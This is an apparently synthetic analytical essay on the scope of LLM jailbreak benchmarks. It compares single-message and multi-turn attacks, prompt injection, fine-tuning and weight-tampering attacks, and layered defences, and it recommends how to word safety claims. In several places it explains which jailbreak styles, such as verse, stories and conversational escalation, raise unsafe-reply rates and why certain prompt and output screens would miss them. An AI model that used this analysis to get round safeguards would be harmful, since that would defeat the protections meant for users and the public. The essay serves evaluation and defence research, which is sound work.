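### Different access needs different tests

MLCommons has published the fullest reasons for leaving these attacks out. Version 0.7 of its jailbreak benchmark, released in February 2026, described a method but reported no scores. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a separate reason for each of five exclusions.

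| Excluded attacks | Reason given in version 0.7 |
|---|---|
| Manipulation over several turns | It depends on the state of the conversation and on an attacker who adapts, which makes prompts hard to label and tests hard to control |
| Attacks on training, such as poisoned data and covert fine-tuning | They need different threat models, test protocols and access |
| Weaknesses in surrounding systems, such as failed authentication | They do not work through the way the model interprets a prompt |
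| Indirect prompt injection | It involves several components, and the origin of an instruction may be unclear |
| Deception of people, such as phishing | Success depends on what a person does afterwards |

According to the paper, if a benchmark dropped these limits and mixed jailbreak prompts with poisoned training data and tool exploits, nobody could tell whether a failure came from the prompt or from the system's setup.

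In version 1.0, released later that year, Maple and colleagues revised the list of excluded attacks and excluded them all for the same reason: they need different access and test protocols. They add that these limits apply to this release and not to the benchmark's eventual scope.

The general reason explains some exclusions much better than others. A fine-tuning attack requires access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service. But anyone who can send one message to a chatbot can usually send a second, and NIST's "query access" covers both. Testing conversations is hard because of the labelling and control problems described in version 0.7.

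That obstacle is real. The MLCommons method sorts every prompt into exactly one of 17 types by the trick it uses, and two people working independently should choose the same type. In a live conversation, the attacker may change tricks between turns. The attacker's later messages also depend on the model's replies, so two models under test would face different messages.

However, the line between adaptive and fixed attacks is less sharp than this suggests. Some attacks in version 1.0 refine a prompt by querying a model repeatedly. MLCommons runs this search on one model and then uses the finished prompts to test others, and it tries to exclude from the test any model that helped build an attack. So the benchmark does include adaptive attacks, but they are adapted to a different model beforehand. A real attacker can refine a prompt against the target itself while sending only one message per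 conversation.

The need for a different protocol is a reason to run a second test, not to leave these attacks out. MLCommons can fairly reply that it plans to run one, and that one release cannot measure everything. That is a reasonable defense of the benchmark's designers, but it does not help a buyer or regulator who has only the single-message score, because being awkward to measure does not make the missing attacks less likely.

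### Fixing everything else isolates one cause

*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025) is a good test of this premise. In it, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues test whether putting a harmful request into verse gets it past a model's safeguards. They assume an attacker who can send only one text prompt and cannot follow up, change the system prompt or adjust the sampling settings. They write that the design "isolates the contribution of literary structure".

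In one part of the study, the team hand-wrote 20 poems in English and Italian. Each ended with an explicit request about weapons, hacking, manipulation or AI systems escaping human control. They sent the poems to 25 models from nine companies, and 62% of the replies were unsafe. GPT-5 nano gave no unsafe replies, while all of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies were unsafe.

The team reports no results for prose versions of the 20 poems, so a reader can't tell from the 62% alone how many of the requests would have worked in prose.

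To compare verse with prose, the team also took 1,200 harmful prompts from AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark, and had DeepSeek-R1 rewrite each one as verse, with instructions to keep the original request and add no harmful detail. They gave both versions to all 25 models and collected about 60,000 replies. Three language models judged each reply by majority vote, and people checked a sample of 600. The share of unsafe replies rose from 8.08% for prose to 43.07% for verse.

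Bisconti and colleagues describe the size of this increase in two incompatible ways. In the abstract, verse raises success rates by up to 18 times. In the introduction, it is up to three times. Their own results allow a check:

| Models | Prose | Verse | Verse divided by prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 | 8.08% | 43.07% | 5.3 |
| Qwen3 Max | 2.93% | 55.44% | 18.9 |
| Google's three | 8.86% | 65.76% | 7.4 |
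| Mistral's three | 21.89% | 70.65% | 3.2 |
| Anthropic's three | 2.11% | 5.24% | 2.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | 2.27% | 0.60% | 0.3 |

The 18-fold figure is correct only for Qwen3 Max, partly because that model answered so few prose requests. No other model exceeds 11-fold. The threefold figure cannot be a maximum, since the models of seven of the nine companies exceed it. The fairest summary is an average increase of about fivefold, or 35 percentage points. The effect was not universal, since Claude Haiku 4.5 was safer in verse than in prose.

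Something about the rewriting almost certainly caused the increase, because both versions of each request went to the same models with the same settings and judges. It is less clear that the cause was poetry. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of metaphor, rhythm and storytelling. The rewriting also followed the style of the handmade poems, which end in a clear instruction, so it may have made some requests more direct than the originals. Asking DeepSeek-R1 to rewrite the same prompts in plain prose, with the same kind of ending, would have tested for that.

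Another weakness is that all three judges were also among the 25 models under test, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, had written the verse. The human check gives some protection against this.

Pairing each prompt with its rewritten version isolated the effect of the rewriting here. Limiting the study to one message made the pairing easier, but researchers can control a conversation in the same way. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues did this by keeping the number of turns constant and changing only the order of the questions. This premise therefore supports careful comparison more than it supports leaving conversations out.

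Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026), not the Hossain team that built TamperBench, make a stronger version of the claim in *The Art of the Jailbreak*. They exclude multi-turn attacks because a single-turn setting "isolates the model's intrinsic vulnerability in input-output mapping" from the effects of conversation and memory. But the conversation is part of the input. In M(θ, s, h, u, d), a reply with h empty is a special case of the model's behaviour, no more intrinsic than a reply with h non-empty.

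Their main measure also leaves out the model's output. The team combined 125 harmful requests with 912 strategies to make 114,000 prompts, then scored each prompt on how much of the original request's meaning it kept and how harmful a classifier judged it to be. Those scores give some indication of how well a prompt disguises a request, but they can't show whether a model would answer it.

The main objection to studying single messages in isolation is that it does not show what real attackers achieve. Amy Chang, who leads AI threat research at Cisco, says in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, "Real adversaries won't stop at the first refusal". Cisco's earlier study of eight open-weight models, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), reported multi-turn success rates two to ten times the single-message rates, though the company's later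 figures show how much such ratios can depend on how testers count.

Real attackers don't have to stick to verse either. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, kept the single-message attacker but asked models to analyse 40 short stories. Across 26 models, 71.3% of the replies were unsafe. The three GPT-5 models had given unsafe replies to between 0% and 10% of the handmade poems, but each did so for at least 35% of the stories. From the poetry results alone, a developer would have thought those models nearly immune to literary disguises.

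The 71.3% should be discounted somewhat. The stories already outline a harmful procedure, so some unsafe replies may have told the attacker little that was new. The team also didn't compare the stories with direct requests, although it repeats its claim to isolate the effect of literary structure.

A defender of testing single messages in isolation can rightly answer that an experiment may find a real weakness without forecasting how often criminals will exploit it. The poetry study is useful to developers because it shows that safety training on ordinary prose did not fully carry over to another style. But Anthropic's 5.24% does not measure the chance that a determined person gets a harmful answer out of Claude.

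### Single-message tests are cheaper and easier to repeat

Leaving out multi-turn attacks greatly reduces the number of replies a study needs. The poetry study needed about 60,000. If every prompt had instead opened a conversation of up to ten exchanges, the limit Zhang, Wei and colleagues used in their controlled tests, it could have needed 600,000, plus a second model to play the attacker.

Later turns also cost more than early ones, because the model has to read the whole conversation again each time. Suppose that every message and every reply is ℓ tokens long. At turn t, the model reads t messages and t − 1 replies, which is (2t − 1)ℓ tokens. Over a conversation of T turns, it reads

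ℓ + 3ℓ + 5ℓ + … + (2T − 1)ℓ = T²ℓ

The model therefore processes 100ℓ tokens over ten turns, compared with 10ℓ for ten separate messages. Many providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed, which reduces the extra cost but doesn't eliminate it.

Fixed prompts also make a test easier to repeat, because a tester can send the same list to next year's model and compare the results. Zhang and colleagues explain that conversations are harder because an attack becomes a series of decisions about what to send, how to use each reply, and when to retry, change direction or stop. When one method beats another, the reason may be better messages, better decisions or just a bigger budget.

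Single-message tests are less repeatable than this suggests, however. While building version 1.0, Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the success rates in the papers that introduced the attacks. They attribute this to differing definitions of success, newer models and different settings. They lost two of their ten selected models when the company hosting them changed its catalogue. One tested model, Qwen 2.5 7B, turned out to have helped generate the prompts for one of the attacks. Because MLCommons keeps its prompts secret, only reviewers it authorises can repeat the test exactly.

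The best objection is that testers can standardise conversations too. Zhang and colleagues did so by giving five attacks the same budget and judges. According to DIGIT, Cisco tested all 15 closed models with the same software and prompt banks. A tester can also replay fixed scripts, but then the attacker no longer adapts.

Standardising still requires a decision about what counts as one attempt. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) describes two conventions. The usual one treats a whole conversation as a single attempt and has the judge read only the last reply. The other treats every turn as an attempt, up to a limit. Using the notation from the first section, let xᵢₙₜ = 1 if the judge rules that the reply at turn t of conversation n about request i is harmful. With R requests, N conversations per request and at most T turns in each, the two rates are

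last reply only = (1 / R) × Σᵢ maxₙ xᵢₙ at the final turn

any turn = (1 / R) × Σᵢ maxₙ,ₜ xᵢₙₜ

The "last reply only" rate misses a conversation in which the model gives harmful instructions at turn three and refuses at turn five, even though the attacker already has the instructions. *SEMA-Auto* calls this a fair comparison with single-message attacks because each conversation gets one chance. The comparison is fair only if the number of calls to the model doesn't matter.

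A standard test can also produce a misleading total. *APort Vault* (2026) tests whether attackers can make AI agents approve payments they should not. At its middle difficulty levels, it ran tens of thousands of attacks as single messages and as conversations. The table gives the number of unauthorised transfers.

| Type of attack | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Forged payment records | 1 of 2,184 | 112 of 2,183 |
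| Claims of authority | 5 of 18,885 | 13 of 17,666 |
| Direct requests for a transfer | 1 of 13,188 | 3 of 12,730 |
| Prompt injection | 1 of 1,358 | 1 of 1,341 |
| Agents registering new powers for themselves | 2 of 210 | 1 of 204 |
| Probing for information | 0 of 812 | 0 of 789 |

Across all techniques, conversations succeeded about 14 times as often as single messages. Without the forged records, the ratio falls to about two, based on 18 transfers in conversations and nine from single messages. Nearly all of the advantage came from that one technique, in one cluster of sessions. The test covers only payments, so other kinds of harm may behave differently, but the result is a good reason to report multi-turn success rates by technique.

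Single-message tests are cheaper, so testers with small budgets can reasonably start with them. The claim that they are more repeatable is much weaker. A fixed multi-turn script is about as repeatable as a fixed prompt. Tests with a live attacker on a set budget are repeatable enough to compare models, though not to reproduce every conversation.

### What works with one message works with more freedom

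Luo and Han write in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* that "Techniques applied in this restrictive setting remain applicable in less restrictive ones", and conclude that single-message tests are the best basis for practical advice about defences. A short derivation shows why the quoted claim is mostly right.

Let S(A) be the set of everything that attacker A could do, and let p(a) be the chance that a particular strategy a succeeds. The attacker's best possible success rate is

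best(A) = max p(a), over every a in S(A)

Now suppose that attacker B can do everything that A can, and perhaps more. Then every strategy in S(A) is also in S(B). B can always copy A's best strategy, so

if S(A) ⊆ S(B), then best(B) ≥ best(A)

If the best single message gets an answer 30% of the time, someone who can hold a conversation can do at least as well by sending that message and stopping. The comparison must use the same model, requests, judge and number of calls.

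Whether the condition holds depends on the attacker:

| Attacker | Can they also send the single message? | Does the inequality hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone holding a conversation | Yes | Yes |
| A developer writing a hostile system prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Someone who fine-tunes or edits their own copy of a model | Yes, to the original | Yes |
| A user directing an agent to do harm | Yes | Only if both tests count the same thing as success |
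| Someone who tampers with another developer's system prompt | No | No |
| Someone who plants text in a web page or email | No | No |

The premise is sound and useful for attackers who meet the condition. A developer who learns that one message breaks a model does not need a multi-turn test to know that conversations can break it too. But the inequality does not fully support the premise.

**The inequality concerns the best attack, but tests use a fixed set.** In Cisco's tests, attacks on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite succeeded 34% of the time with single messages and 7.89% of the time in conversation, which Conley and Chang describe as the lowest rate of any model they tested. If the two sets of requests were similar, the model's real exposure in conversation is at least 34%, and the results don't contradict the inequality.

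Something similar explains why the three MLCommons systems gave fewer unsafe replies to jailbreaks than to plain requests. The benchmark averages over a fixed list of techniques, some of which work worse than asking directly. Anyone who knows a jailbreak can also send the plain request, so knowing jailbreaks cannot make the best attacker worse off. Luo and Han also found jailbreaks that did worse than plain requests in their own tests. With five calls per request, three famous role-play personas drew no harmful replies from GPT-4o, while plain requests drew them on 7% of topics.

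A test can respect the inequality by including the narrower attacks in the wider set and counting a request as broken if any of them works. Luo and Han count in this way within each family of attacks. With V variants of an attack and N tries of each, their rate is

(1 / R) × Σᵢ maxₙ,ᵥ xᵢₙᵥ, where N × V stays within a fixed number of calls

Adding a variant can lower this rate if the limit on calls is fixed, because each variant then gets fewer tries, but not if the test also adds calls.

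**The inequality does not preserve rankings.** It compares two attackers against one model, while a ranking compares two models. Suppose single messages succeed 5% of the time on one model and 10% on another. Conversations must be able to succeed at least 5% of the time on the first and 10% on the second. Rates of 90% and 12% would satisfy both conditions and reverse the order.

This happens in Cisco's results, where Gemini 3 Pro looked safer than Nova 2 Lite on single messages and far less safe in conversation. In a closer case from the figures in SiliconANGLE (2026), GPT-5.4 did slightly better than Claude Opus 4.6 on single messages (2.7% against 3.6%) and clearly worse in conversation (24.7% against 16.2%). The single-message gap is small enough to be chance, so it might be better to call the two models tied on that test.

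**It does not claim that defences work.** Luo and Han tested 15 defences, alone and in combination. Their most secure combination screens the prompt with two separate models, alters the prompt, and has three more models check the finished exchange. It reduced the success rate of five representative attacks by an average of 97.4% on two older models, 100% on GPT-5.4 mini and 96.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It also rejected about 8% of 250 harmless questions written to be close to the boundary between harmless and harmful.

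With this defence in place, we still know only that best(B) is at least best(A), so a near-zero success rate for single-message attacks puts no upper limit on the rate for conversations. Luo and Han's conclusion about practical advice requires a defence's success to carry over from single messages to conversations, but the sentence they base it on supports only the claim that attacks carry over.

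Given how the defences work, a program that screens incoming prompts would probably find little to flag in a Crescendo message. A program that checks the model's reply should do better, because the harmful text still has to appear there. Splitting a request across several sessions might get past both. Luo and Han did not test any of this. They chose their five attacks for working on undefended models, and they acknowledge that this selection may leave out attacks aimed at particular defences.

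*DoubtProbe* has the same gap. It reduces a prompt to a structured outline, rebuilds the prompt from the outline, and checks for lost information, which tends to occur when someone has hidden a request inside a puzzle or code. A second check looks for harmful meaning in the original prompt. Yin and colleagues report that the average attack success rate fell from 23.7% to 3.3%. A short, innocent-looking follow-up in a conversation would lose nothing in the rebuilding and contain nothing harmful, so both checks should let it through.

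**It fails for indirect injection.** Someone who plants text in an email writes part of d but doesn't control u. They can't use the single-message attacker's strategies, so S(A) is not a subset of S(B), and the argument doesn't show which success rate is higher. The injected text has less authority than a user's message, but it can contain a request that refusal training does not cover, so it could succeed less often or much more often. OpenAI found that indirect injections succeeded far more often than direct ones against GPT-5.6 Sol, which doesn't conflict with the inequality because the inequality doesn't apply to indirect injection.

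Some jailbreak techniques carry over to planted text, because their wording can help an attacker get an agent to do something it would normally refuse. But a low single-message success rate is no evidence that a model will ignore instructions in a web page.

### Other people own the other defences

This premise is more often implied than stated. Maple and colleagues mention in version 0.7 that some security frameworks sort threats by the part of a system they affect, which makes it easy to assign each defence to a team. A model's developer trains it to refuse, the company that builds an application writes the system prompt and chooses the model's tools, and a company that sells fine-tuning screens its customers' data. On this view, a jailbreak study tests the model developer's part, and other tests can cover the rest.

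Maple and colleagues do not offer this as a reason for leaving attacks out. They criticise such frameworks for putting attacks that need different test methods side by side. Luo and Han come closer to the premise. They study only defences that a company can add around a model, and leave out safety training because most companies that use a model cannot see its weights or afford to retrain it. That is a sensible limit for a study meant to advise those companies.

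If testing is divided by owner, some attacks may go untested. Injection is the most likely to be missed, because it works across the boundary between the model and the application. The model's developer can blame the application for giving an agent too much power, and the application's developer can blame the model for following the planted instruction. At Cline, where the project's software pasted a stranger's text into the prompt, a test by either developer alone could have passed. Version 0.7 leaves injection out partly because the origin of an instruction is hard to establish, which also makes it hard to say who is responsible for the defence.

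Outsiders cannot always fill the gap. MLCommons left closed models out of version 1.0 partly because the terms of hosted services may prohibit adversarial testing. An open-weight model may have no separate application developer, fine-tuning service or monitoring team, because whoever downloads it takes on all three roles, and that person may be the attacker.

However, many owners do test their own part. Anthropic publishes results for prompt injection, and OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as it could before releasing it. The objection is therefore about how many attacks go untested, and only an audit of what developers and outside testers have measured can show that.

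A single-message test can also measure several owners' defences at once, although only against someone who sends one message. Maple and colleagues point out that their benchmark assumes nothing about what lies behind the interface, so they could run it as easily on a finished product, with its filters and system prompt in place, as on a bare model. They expect products with such protections to resist attacks better.

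## When leaving them out is not justified, and how to state the scope

There are good reasons to study single messages separately, and a study can reasonably leave out a class of attack as long as its claim does not depend on what attackers of that class could do.

### Claims that survive an exclusion

One working attack proves that a model can be jailbroken, regardless of any results from conversations, tools or fine-tuning. A study can also support a causal claim without testing every kind of attack. The poetry study left out all other kinds and still showed that rewriting requests as verse produced more unsafe replies.

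Claims of safety are much more fragile, because an attack that nobody tried can refute them. Let 𝒜 be the set of attackers a claim is about, and r the highest success rate it allows. In the notation of the previous section, the claim is

best(A) ≤ r, for every attacker A in 𝒜

Researchers can leave out a class of attack without weakening this claim if nobody in 𝒜 can carry it out, or if another result already shows that its success rate cannot exceed r. The difficulty of testing an attack does not justify leaving it out. Claims that one model is safer than another need the same care, because single-message and multi-turn tests can rank two models in opposite orders.

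### Four products and one claim

Suppose a company says its product is "safe against misuse". In NIST's sense, misuse concerns what the product's own users can get it to do, so 𝒜 consists of those users. What they can do depends on the product. The table shows whether a study can leave out each class of attack and still support the claim.

| Class left out | Closed chatbot without tools | Email agent on a closed model | Open-weight release | Closed model with paid fine-tuning |
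|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn escalation | No | No | No | No |
| Changes to the system prompt | Yes, if users cannot write it | Yes, if users cannot write it | No | No |
| Tool-use exploits | Yes | No | No | Yes, if customers cannot connect tools |
| Fine-tuning attacks | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| White-box attacks | Yes, while the weights stay secret | Yes, while the weights stay secret | No | Yes, while the weights stay secret |

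A single-message study comes closest to supporting the claim for a closed chatbot, but it still leaves out conversations, which every user can hold. Conley and Chang found that attack success rates for single messages and conversations differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of their 15 closed models. They propose that companies review any model with a gap that large by hand. Since the two rates count different things, 15 points is only a rough threshold for review. They also tested the models without the system prompts and filters of a finished product, so the chatbot's developer still needs to test the chatbot itself.

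The study should also include adversarial suffixes found on open-weight models, since an attacker can send them in a single message. If the company also sells API access, a claim might be true of the chatbot but false of the underlying model, because API customers control more of the input.

**The email agent.** Indirect injection is relevant to misuse even when the attacker is the user, because users can plant text by emailing themselves and asking the agent to deal with the message. A study of this agent therefore needs to cover text that arrives through tools, and to judge what the agent does as well as what it writes. Most people would also take "safe against misuse" to mean that strangers can't turn the agent against its owner, and a low jailbreak rate is almost no evidence of that.

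When a model's weights are released openly, anyone can download it, so attackers can use all five classes of attack. A developer can avoid testing each class by removing the model's refusals and measuring how much help it then gives, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If even that version could not help with a serious attack, there is little need to find out which prompts get past the refusals. The tampering experiments on Llama 3 8B suggest that fine-tuning gives a good estimate of the most help an attacker could get from a model, though not a guaranteed upper limit.

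This works only for harms that need skill or knowledge the model lacks. For hate speech or defamation, the text itself is the harm, and almost any capable model can write it once its refusals are gone. The developer of an open-weight model can hardly claim that the model is safe against such misuse. At most, they could show that the release adds little to what people can already get elsewhere.

A company that sells fine-tuning learns little about customers who alter the model if it tests only the original. Testers need to upload data designed to get past the company's screening, then attack the resulting model, including through conversations and system prompts that the customer controls. They can leave out most white-box attacks because the weights stay on the company's servers.

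An exclusion can become reasonable when the product changes. Once OpenAI stops accepting new fine-tuning jobs in January 2027, a study of a later OpenAI model could leave out customer fine-tuning, unless the company brings the service back. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will still need testing as long as they run.

### Do other studies fill the gaps?

A study does not have to cover every attack if other studies cover the rest. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) checks whether they do by mapping known attacks and marking which parts of the map the main benchmarks test. All four authors work at Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products.

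They built the map in five steps:

1. They took 932 papers, published between 2023 and the first half of 2026, from a public database of AI vulnerabilities.
2. They had the model Gemini 3.1 Pro list every attack in each paper that works on a finished model. It found 6,366 mentions in 863 of the papers.
3. They merged different names for the same attack, which left 2,521. GCG alone had 29 names.
4. They sorted the attacks into a list of 507 types. Only 401 of these types contain an attack from the papers. The team wrote the other 106 from general security knowledge, so it is misleading to say that the papers contain 507 types of attack.
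5. They placed each type in a grid. The four rows describe what the attack achieves, and the six columns describe which defence it gets past.

The table's columns cover attacks that override the ranking of instructions, persuade or deceive the model, disguise the text, use images or sound, arrive through outside content, or exploit the model's internals. Each number is a count of attack types, and the names are the benchmarks that test that cell.

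| Result of the attack | Instructions | Persuasion | Disguise | Images or sound | Outside content | Internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | 78, HarmBench (partly) | 108, HarmBench | 125, HarmBench | 53, HarmBench (partly) | 0 | 13 |
| Harmful action | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45, InjecAgent and AgentDojo | 0 |
| Stolen information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0, InjecAgent and AgentDojo | 13 |
| Disrupted service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

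The three benchmarks, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, cover at most six of the 24 cells, or 25%. Three more benchmarks that test only for harmful text (AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT) add no cells. In Iyer and colleagues' table, InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells and HarmBench shares none with either, although the paper says that the three have no cells in common.

The 25% depends heavily on how the team counted. Leaving out the two cells that HarmBench covers only partly reduces the number of covered cells from six to four. Counting attack types instead of cells raises the coverage to about 80%, or about 55% without the partly covered cells, because HarmBench tests the cells that researchers have studied most. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells because the number of types reflects how much attention researchers have paid to an attack, not how dangerous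 it is. This objection to the 80% is fair, but counting cells assumes that all 24 matter equally, which is no easier to defend.

Which cells matter depends on the claim. NIST does not count disrupting a service as misuse, so a study of misuse can ignore the bottom row, which leaves six of the 18 cells. If the claim concerns only harmful text, the benchmarks cover four of six cells.

One of the covered cells also shows a problem with the sorting. The grid has no attack types for stealing information through outside content, yet InjecAgent has 544 test cases for such attacks. Iyer and colleagues attribute the empty cell to gaps in their collection of papers. It seems at least as likely that they sorted such attacks into the row for harmful actions, since an agent usually has to act to leak anything.

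When the team checked its sorting, people judged 184 of 200 sampled classifications correct, and a second AI model chose the same cell 80.5% of the time. Sorting errors don't change which cells the benchmarks cover, because the researchers placed the benchmarks by hand. The collection of papers is a bigger weakness. Iyer and colleagues compared it with another survey's reference list and found that it included only eight of the 26 relevant attack papers cited there. They say the techniques in the missing 18 had reached their list through other papers that cite them.

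The grid is a poor guide to the attacks that single-message studies leave out. It has no column for the number of turns, which makes conversations look better covered than they are. Iyer and colleagues list multi-turn attacks, including Crescendo, among methods of deceiving a model, and HarmBench gets full credit for the persuasion cell with five methods that each send a single message. The grid also omits fine-tuning and data poisoning. Gemini had found 414 types of attack on training, but the team set them aside because they need a different threat model.

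However, the benchmarks in the audit all date from 2023 or 2024. Researchers have since published tests for multi-turn conversations, conflicts between system prompts and user messages, and tampering with weights. By late 2026, each excluded class had at least one public test.

However, these tests use different models, judges and numbers of attempts, so a reader can rarely use them to tell how one model holds up against all of these attacks. MLCommons tested GPT-OSS 120B with single messages and OpenAI tested it with fine-tuning, but even these results can't be combined. MLCommons measured how often replies were unsafe, while OpenAI measured how much expert knowledge the fine-tuned model had.

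### What official documents expect

The most specific official text is the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies that sign it agree to make their safeguards "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", taking into account how they release the model. A company that publishes its weights therefore has to consider attackers that a company with a closed model can ignore. This is much the same test as the one used for the four products above.

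The chapter's appendix on evaluation goes further by calling for testers to get at least as much out of the model as the relevant misusers could, and to test it with the tools it is likely to have in use. Where appropriate, they should have access to its activations and gradients, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies also have to give the EU's AI Office the system prompt and explain how they tested the model.

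The appendix doesn't mention conversations or planted instructions, and it doesn't set a number of turns or attempts. But a company could hardly match real misusers without holding conversations, so testing only single messages would be hard to defend under it. The chapter covers only the most advanced models and only what it calls systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The experts who led the drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations.

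The code is voluntary, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which are binding. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), those rules took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement due to begin a year later. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the chapter may also indicate which norms will shape expectations outside Europe.

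The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems will also be binding. Conley and Chang write that these rules will require robustness and cybersecurity testing from December 2027 but don't specify whether the tests should use single messages or conversations. They write that NIST's guidance on managing AI risk doesn't specify this either. Cisco would benefit from stricter rules, but the rules and the guidance do lack this detail.

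NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), is the source of the four attacker goals used above. It names more kinds of attack but is not binding, and its terms are intended to inform later standards and practice guides. The OECD summarises the taxonomy's coverage of generative AI as supply-chain attacks, direct and indirect prompt injection, misuse, and the security of agents. The taxonomy lists attacks but does not specify which ones a particular product has to withstand.

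The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is also voluntary. It lists data poisoning and indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from other software, and the government wants it to become the basis of a global standard.

International standards bodies were also working on AI testing in 2026. Maple and colleagues report contributing to one of these projects, ISO/IEC 42119-8, but their advice was about disclosing results responsibly. The MLCommons assessment standard, now at version 1.4, defines an unsafe reply but does not specify what an attacker may do, so two studies could both follow it and test very different attackers.

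### What a scope statement should contain

Maple and colleagues argue that a benchmark meant for procurement, release decisions or regulatory reports must explain why each attack is in or out, and what remains uncovered. A useful scope statement can be short if it covers these seven points:

| Item | What to state | Likely misreading without it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | What the attacker can see and change | Taking a result for chat users as a result for paying developers |
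| System prompt | Its text, or that the tester left it blank | Assuming that the product will behave like the bare model |
| Turns | The maximum per conversation, and whether the attacker can react to replies | Taking a result for single messages as a result for conversations |
| Attempts | The number per request, and whether one success is enough | Taking an average over attempts as the risk from someone who keeps trying |
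| Judge | What counts as harmful, who decides, and how often they are wrong | Treating a difference between judges as a difference between models |
| Tools | What the model can operate, and who can write the content it reads | Taking refusals to write something as refusals to do it |
| Weights | Whether anyone can download or fine-tune the model | Assuming that the tested safeguards will stay in place |

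The scope statement needs separate entries for the attacker's access in the test and the availability of the model's weights, because a test may give the attacker less access than real attackers have, as the MLCommons benchmark does.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, gives a similar list of six elements for any safety test. Unlike the table, it covers the exact model version and settings such as temperature, as well as any loss of usefulness on harmless requests, including how often the model refuses them. It also recommends fixing the number of attempts before the test begins, so that nobody can choose the most flattering figure afterwards.

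For multi-turn tests, they ask researchers to report four things:

- **The maximum number of turns.**
- **Whether the attacker sees hidden signals about the model's policy.** A filter's score, for example, could tell an attacker that a message came close to working, which an ordinary user would not know.
- **Whether the conversation starts afresh for each trial.** If it doesn't, a later trial may succeed because of something the model wrote in an earlier one.
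- **Whether success means one harmful reply or a completed harmful task.** An attacker may get one piece of a procedure and never get the rest.

Ulurmak and Kurban based the list on their own judgement from reading the literature, and they did not test whether following it makes results easier to compare. The studies of conversations suggest adding whether the attacker writes each message after seeing the last reply and whether the attacker can edit the model's earlier replies.

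### Rewriting "the model resists jailbreaks"

If a supplier cited the MLCommons benchmark to say that GPT-OSS 120B "resists jailbreaks", the claim would go well beyond the results. Attacks did raise the model's share of unsafe replies by only 3.3 percentage points over plain requests, compared with an average of about 21 points for the three smaller models.

"Resists" suggests a precision that the test lacks. MLCommons sent the model 264 plain requests. If about 11% of the replies were unsafe, the average for all eight systems, the margin of error on that share alone would be

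1.96 × √(0.11 × 0.89 / 264) ≈ 0.038

or nearly four points either way. Using the same requests in both conditions should make the comparison somewhat more precise than this, but mistakes by the judge add further uncertainty. The result is good evidence against a very large rise and weak evidence about whether there was any rise at all.

MLCommons also grades each system, but the grades would be no better support for the word "resists", because most of them are relative. A system earns "Good" if its rate of unsafe replies is between 0.5 and 1.5 times that of a reference system. If the reference system gave unsafe replies 10% of the time, a system that gave them 14% of the time would still be "Good".

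"Jailbreaks" is too broad a term for these results, which cover eleven known techniques, each delivered in a single text message. The results cover only seven of the eight categories in the benchmark's classification, because MLCommons dropped its only technique based on deceptive framing.

The supplier also can't limit the claim to one subject, such as "resists jailbreaks about weapons", because Maple and colleagues publish results for each hazard only as averages over all eight systems. They withhold the figures for individual systems because they cannot yet give a proper margin of error.

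The results support a longer sentence:

In MLCommons' 2026 test of 264 harmful requests, an automated judge rated GPT-OSS 120B's replies unsafe 3.3 percentage points more often when testers used eleven known single-message jailbreak techniques than when they asked directly. No margin of error was published for this difference.

The supplier should add a second sentence on what the test left out:

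> MLCommons did not test multi-turn conversations, tools, or changes to the system prompt or weights, and anyone who downloads this model can use all of them.

A company that plans to run the model behind a chat window could start from the first sentence, but would then need to test conversations with its own system prompt and filters in place. The second sentence matters more to someone deciding whether the weights were safe to publish, because OpenAI's own fine-tuning had already brought the model's refusals of unsafe prompts close to zero.
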